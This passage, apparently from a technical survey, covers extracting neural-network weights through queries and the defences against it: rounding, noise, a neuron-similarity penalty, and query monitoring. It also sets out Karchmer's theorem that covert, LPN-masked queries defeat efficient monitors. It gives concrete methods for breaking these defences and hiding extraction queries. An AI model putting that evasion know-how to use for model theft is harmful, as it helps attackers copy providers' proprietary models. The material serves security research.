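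The output neuron subtracts these values from a bias of about 1. If they are all 0, the network returns the bias. Otherwise, the result is negative before the ReLU, so the network returns 0. The noise doesn't change this, because it shifts the bias and the outgoing weights by at most 0.1 each, and 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 is more than 1.1. Someone who knows the noise but not the secret can therefore calculate the exact labels from the generator's output bits, as the reduction requires.

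Every network whose weights are close enough to those of one of these hard networks is therefore also hard. But the noise is small enough that the planted design still works, and there is no reason to think training leads to one of the small regions around them. The hardness also does not extend to value queries, because the network's answers on valid inputs are still easy to read. An attacker can use them to recover the generator's secret bits by swapping positions, as in the unperturbed case.

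### No known hardness for value queries

No existing result appears to prove that networks with random, perturbed or trained weights are hard to copy for an attacker with value queries.

| Result | Weights | Inputs | Assumption | Access covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Random, many layers | Uniform bits | None | Statistical queries |
| Daniely and Vardi | Random, one hidden layer and a cap | Chosen by an adversary | Random K-SAT | Random examples |
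| Daniely and colleagues | Planted, then perturbed | Gaussian | Local generators | Random examples |
| Chen and colleagues | Planted, with a random key | Gaussian | DDH or learning with errors | Value queries |

The method that protects the perturbed networks from noise does not carry over easily to cipher networks. It works because only one hidden layer depends on the secret, and the layer before it is public. In a cipher network, several successive layers depend on the key. Noise also changes the weights that were zero, so it connects neurons that were separate. Traces of the key would leak into the penalty, and an attacker could see them in the output on the ramps. That would not necessarily lead to an attack, but the proof requires the code-breaker to calculate the network's exact outputs, which would no longer be possible.

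There is some evidence that random ReLU networks do not closely resemble ciphers, although deep random networks might seem the most likely to be hard without a planted key. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that wide random ReLU networks, used to sort bit strings into two classes, are insensitive to large changes in their input. Flipping one input bit changes a PRF's output half the time, but would hardly ever change such a network's label, so an attacker could easily distinguish the network from a random function. The network could still be hard to copy. A function that ignored most of its input bits and encrypted the rest would be hard to copy, yet flipping single bits would usually distinguish it from a random function too.

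Training may add structure that makes a network easier to copy. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) argues that we should not expect to turn arbitrary networks into simpler models, and that success must depend on structure in the trained weights. One candidate for this structure is that the useful intermediate results of a computation are linear functions of the neurons' activations. If a network computes a decision tree and has this property, the paper's algorithm finds the tree in polynomial time. In experiments, the algorithm extracted trees from deep networks trained to compute them.

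That algorithm needs access to the network's internals, which an extraction attacker does not have. But for decision trees, query access is nearly as good. Boix-Adserà cites an earlier algorithm that uses only queries. It learns a tree of size s on d uniformly random bits in time of about d² · s^O(log log s), which is only slightly more than polynomial. The best guarantee for learning from random examples is d^O(log s).

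It is less clear whether training makes ReLU networks easier to extract in practice, because extracting MNIST networks was slow and Ito and colleagues found persistent neurons in trained networks.

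## Defences and a theorem about their limits

Nobody has proved that ordinary training makes a network hard to extract, but a provider can deliberately try to make extraction hard. Carlini and colleagues point out that cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand attacks that use chosen inputs, and would find it "deeply surprising" if neural networks withstood such attacks without being designed to.

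### Rounding the outputs

The 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues compares the outputs for very close inputs, and rounding erases small differences between outputs. Suppose the network's slope is 3 and the provider rounds every output to three decimal places. Two inputs 10⁻⁶ apart then nearly always get the same output, so the attacker measures a slope of zero or, rarely, 1,000.

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed that rounding confidence scores to three or four decimal places severely weakened its attacks on several kinds of model, though not on regression trees. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja (2026), in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, tested rounding against the 2020 attack. They rounded outputs to the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. With N = 64, which changes practically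 nothing, the attack extracted eight of nine small networks. With N = 32, rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion, too little for a customer to notice, but the attack extracted none of the networks. It relies on output differences of around 10⁻¹¹, and the rounding step is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Rounding the weights to 16 bits did not stop the attack. The rounded network is still a ReLU network with exact outputs, and the attacker recovers the rounded weights.

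Noman and colleagues then designed an attack that takes larger steps. In the example, two inputs 0.1 apart give outputs that differ by 0.3, with an error of at most 0.001, so the attacker learns the slope to within 0.01. The attack widens each step until the outputs are at least 64 rounding increments apart. The two inputs must lie in the same affine region of the network, so the attack also checks that the output at their midpoint is close to the average of the other two outputs. It measures slopes along random lines, subtracts neighbouring slopes to get candidate weight vectors, and groups the candidates by direction.

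They ran this attack on six networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons.

| N | Rounding step | Networks extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 of 6 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 of 6 |
| 18 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 of 6 |
| 16 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 of 6 |
| 14 or less | 10⁻⁴ or more | 0 of 6 |

The standard for success was low, since a network counted as extracted if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output. The best copies had relative errors of about 10⁻⁴ at N = 32 and just under 10⁻¹ at N = 20, so rounding made the copies much less accurate even when it didn't prevent extraction.

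The attack fails at coarse rounding because the steps it needs no longer fit inside a region. Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to 8 bits, which introduces a relative error of about 10⁻³ in the outputs, is safe. However, in a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers of 15 neurons, their own attack produced a copy with a relative error of 11% at 8 bits. This one network is enough to show that 8 bits is not safe in general. The rounding needed to stop the attack depends on how steep the network is and how large its regions are. Coarser rounding also makes the outputs less accurate for every customer, whereas a longer key makes a cipher harder to attack without making it less accurate.

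Rounding also does little against attackers who train a copy on the victim's answers. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimal places had almost no effect on the copies' accuracy. When the victim returned only zeros and ones, most copies still reached more than 80% accuracy. Hard-label attacks can extract the weights of some networks even when the victim returns only the predicted class.

### Adding noise

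A provider could add random noise instead, but an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Reducing noise of size 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ takes about a million repetitions, which makes the attack much slower but not infeasible. Rounding up or down at random has the same weakness. If the provider rounds 0.3 up to 1 with probability 0.3 and down to 0 otherwise, the average of many answers approaches 0.3, while ordinary rounding returns 0 every time.

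The provider could prevent this by using a pseudorandom function to compute the noise from the input, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But the attacker can then query many different inputs in one region and fit an affine function to the answers, which averages the noise out again. For the same reason, the noise that defeats LLL on the cosine neuron gives little protection against value queries.

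For classifiers, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats a defence as a random procedure that sometimes returns the wrong label. In the setting it analyses, the defence increases the number of queries an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor. For example, if each answer is independently wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote over 15 answers to the same query is wrong only 0.4% of the time.

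### Neurons that resemble one another

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, change the weights instead of the answers. They add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then makes the neurons' weight vectors more alike. The network stays the same size, so answering a query takes no extra time. Since the attacks recover one layer at a time, Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough.

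They expect similar neurons to switch on and off together. If neurons with weight vectors a and b both switch between two inputs, the slope changes by c₁a + c₂b, where c₁ and c₂ are their effects on the output. The attacker sees only this sum and cannot isolate either neuron. But this argument fails for their own example, in which a and b are equal. The sum is then (c₁ + c₂)a, which has the same direction as a, so the attacker can replace the two neurons with one. The defence can work only if the neurons are similar but not identical.

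Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on 13 networks with 784 inputs, seven of them trained on MNIST. The attack took between 14 minutes and 4 hours on the unprotected networks and failed on the protected ones within a 48-hour limit. The defence raised or lowered the MNIST networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point. For a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they calculated that the defence reduced the attack's probability of success from 0.74 to 0.0017.

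That probability is misleading. It estimates the share of inputs on which the two least similar neurons in the first layer are in different states, but an attacker can choose inputs instead of querying at random, and so can search for the narrow strip between the two neurons' boundaries. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their defence "does not improve the theoretical security" and that the attack remains polynomial.

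NC State researchers call their defence the first against cryptanalytic extraction, and their university announced it that way (NC State, 2025). However, *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) had already proposed inserting small networks into a model that pass on a slightly altered copy of their input.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke the new defence in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They first checked whether similar neurons switch together. Around each critical point the attack found in six protected networks, they tried 1,571 directions, or about 1.6 million probes in total at each step size. No probe made two first-layer neurons switch with steps of 10⁻⁴·⁵ or less, and only 15 did with steps of 10⁻⁴. Even if two neurons' boundaries are nearly parallel, a small enough step crosses only one of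 them unless they meet at the critical point.

The original attack failed at a later stage, when it grouped measurements that seemed to come from the same neuron. To compare two measured weight vectors, it divides each by one of its coordinates and counts how many of the other coordinates agree. With 784 inputs, ten agreeing coordinates are enough for a match, however much the other 774 differ, and one false match merges two whole groups. The attack put all the first-layer neurons into a single group in the four protected networks with two hidden layers, but made no false matches in the unprotected versions.

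Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that uses every coordinate. Take the measurements

p = (2, 4, −6, 8) and q = (1, 2, −3, −1).

After division by the first coordinate, they become (1, 2, −3, 4) and (1, 2, −3, −1), which agree in three places out of four. The new rule finds the number λ that brings λq closest to p. Here λ is 4/3, and the difference p − λq is 88% as long as p, so the rule rejects the match. For two measurements of the same neuron, the difference would be close to zero. The rule also checks that the same λ fits the biases, which distinguishes neurons with parallel boundaries.

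With no other change, the attack recovered every first-layer signature in all six protected networks, where the original rule had recovered none. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack needed 27 to 200 critical points per network.

Wu and colleagues did not go on to recover the signs or the later layers. Similar neurons might still make those steps harder, since Foerster and colleagues found that they can cause the vote on a neuron's sign to give the wrong answer. But the defence applies to the first layer, where the attacker controls 784 inputs and there are at most 64 neurons in these networks. The attacker can therefore find the signs by solving linear equations, unless the neurons are so alike that rounding errors make the solution unreliable.

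### Watching the queries

A provider can also look for customers whose queries resemble an attack. The attacks on ReLU networks are easy to spot because they use huge numbers of queries, many of them close together on straight lines. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) describes a "cat-and-mouse sequence" of query monitors and attacks that evade them, with no rigorous guarantee for either side.

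The lattice networks are hard to learn from random examples but easy to extract with chosen inputs. In theory, a monitor could therefore protect these networks even from skilled attackers by making every customer send random inputs.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) formalises observational defences, which are algorithms that try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches malicious clients before they can reverse-engineer the model. Karchmer shows that a defence with both properties can give provable security, provided the model is hard to learn from random examples.

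The difficulty is that an attacker's queries don't have to be random. They only have to look random to an efficient monitor.

### How to hide a query

Canetti and Karchmer had already shown how to construct such queries. They imagine a biologist who must run her experiments in public but wants nobody else to learn from the results. A covert learning algorithm must approximate the unknown function well. An efficient program with access only to random examples must also be able to produce fake records of queries and answers that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real ones. Such an observer therefore learns nothing from the real records that it couldn't learn from random examples.

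The method relies on the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). If LPN is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish noisy parities from random bits, so the learner can use them to disguise a query.

Suppose the model computes a parity with the secret 1010, and the attacker wants to query 1000 to learn the first bit. The attacker first queries some random inputs.

| Random input | Model's answer |
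|---|---|
| 1011 | 0 |
| 0110 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1 |

The attacker secretly picks the first and third inputs, adds them modulo 2 to get 0110, and flips a random bit to get the mask, 0111. The attacker then adds the mask to 1000 to get 1111, which it sends to the model. The model returns 0. To remove the mask, the attacker adds the outputs for the two chosen inputs, which are 0 and 1, to this 0 and gets 1, the first bit of the secret. The flipped bit did not affect the result because the secret has a 0 in that position. A 1 there would have made the result wrong, so the attacker repeats the process with new masks.

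With four bits, a monitor could try every possible mask. With thousands, recognising the masked queries would mean solving LPN.

The same masks work for decision trees, which classify an input by testing one bit at a time. A small decision tree is close to a weighted combination of parities, each on only a few bits, and the attacker looks for parities that correlate with the model's outputs. The flipped bits in the masks weaken this correlation more for parities on more bits. If each bit flips with probability 10%, a parity on b bits keeps 0.8ᵇ of its correlation, which is 11% for 10 bits but 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 100. The method therefore finds only parities on about log d bits, where d is the number of input bits, but these are enough to approximate a decision tree of polynomial size.

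### The theorem

Karchmer's main theorem concerns models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. It states that no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound and also satisfy a basic form of completeness, unless LPN has a subexponential algorithm, which would be faster than the best one known.

The proof starts from completeness, which requires the defence to admit clients who send random inputs. If the defence stopped covert attackers noticeably more often than these clients, it could be used to tell masked queries from random ones, and so to solve LPN. If LPN is hard, a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of benign clients can therefore stop only about 1% of covert attackers, and the rest copy the model. The attackers don't need to know how the monitor works or adapt to it.

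A successful monitor would break LPN, so the cryptographic assumption here protects the attacker rather than the provider, unlike in the theorem about cipher networks, where a successful attacker would break a pseudorandom function.

Decision trees are a natural test case because researchers believe learning them efficiently requires chosen queries. If random examples were enough to learn the model, monitoring would be pointless, since a benign client could copy it too.

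The theorem is less relevant to real services because it concerns inputs made of independent random bits. Karchmer extends covert learning to a wider family of distributions with independent coordinates, but only for functions that depend on a logarithmic number of inputs. Customers of an image classifier send photographs, whose pixels are far from independent. A monitor could reject random noise without inconveniencing them, and no theorem guarantees that an attacker can disguise queries as photographs.

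The theorem also does not provide a hidden version of the attacks on ReLU networks. Those attacks compare inputs on either side of a boundary, and it is not known whether masked queries could replace these comparisons. Limiting each customer's total queries is a different kind of defence, because it doesn't depend on telling attackers and benign clients apart.

### What a defence with a proof would need

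A cryptographic proof that a defence works would have to rule out every efficient attack, even by someone who knows the defence. A provider could easily meet this standard against exact copying by replacing the last digit of every answer with the output of a pseudorandom function of the input. A functionally equivalent copy would have to predict those digits, which is infeasible without the function's key. Customers would lose one digit of precision.

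A thief would ignore the last digit, so this defence hides its own key but not the model. To prevent approximate copies as well, the defence would have to make much of the output unpredictable, as a cipher network does, and a customer who wanted a diagnosis would receive mostly pseudorandom bits. The provider could give customers a key to remove those bits, but the attacker may be a customer and would then have the key too.

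*OML* (2024), a paper on distributing models while controlling their use, describes another cost. It proves that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. To keep attackers from making a copy with error ε, except with probability δ, a provider must limit the number of answers to

N < c(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d here measures the complexity of the class of models and c is a constant. With c = 1, d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is about a million answers. A popular service might reach that in a day, and customers could pool their answers. The formula assumes random inputs, so an attacker who chooses them may need fewer.

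The paper also gives a construction based on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient analysis can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. This could protect the weights in a file that customers run on their own computers. It would add no protection for a hosted model, because its customers never see the file.

A provider could instead restrict the inputs cryptographically, for example by answering only photographs signed by approved cameras. An attacker could not submit a masked query without forging a signature, and would have to learn from whatever the camera produced. That is much closer to learning from random examples, which has been proved hard for some networks with two hidden layers. But customers could no longer crop or edit their photographs, and an attacker could still use an approved camera to photograph a chosen image on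 a screen. The provider would also need a proof that its own network is hard to learn from such photographs, and no such proof is known for a trained network.
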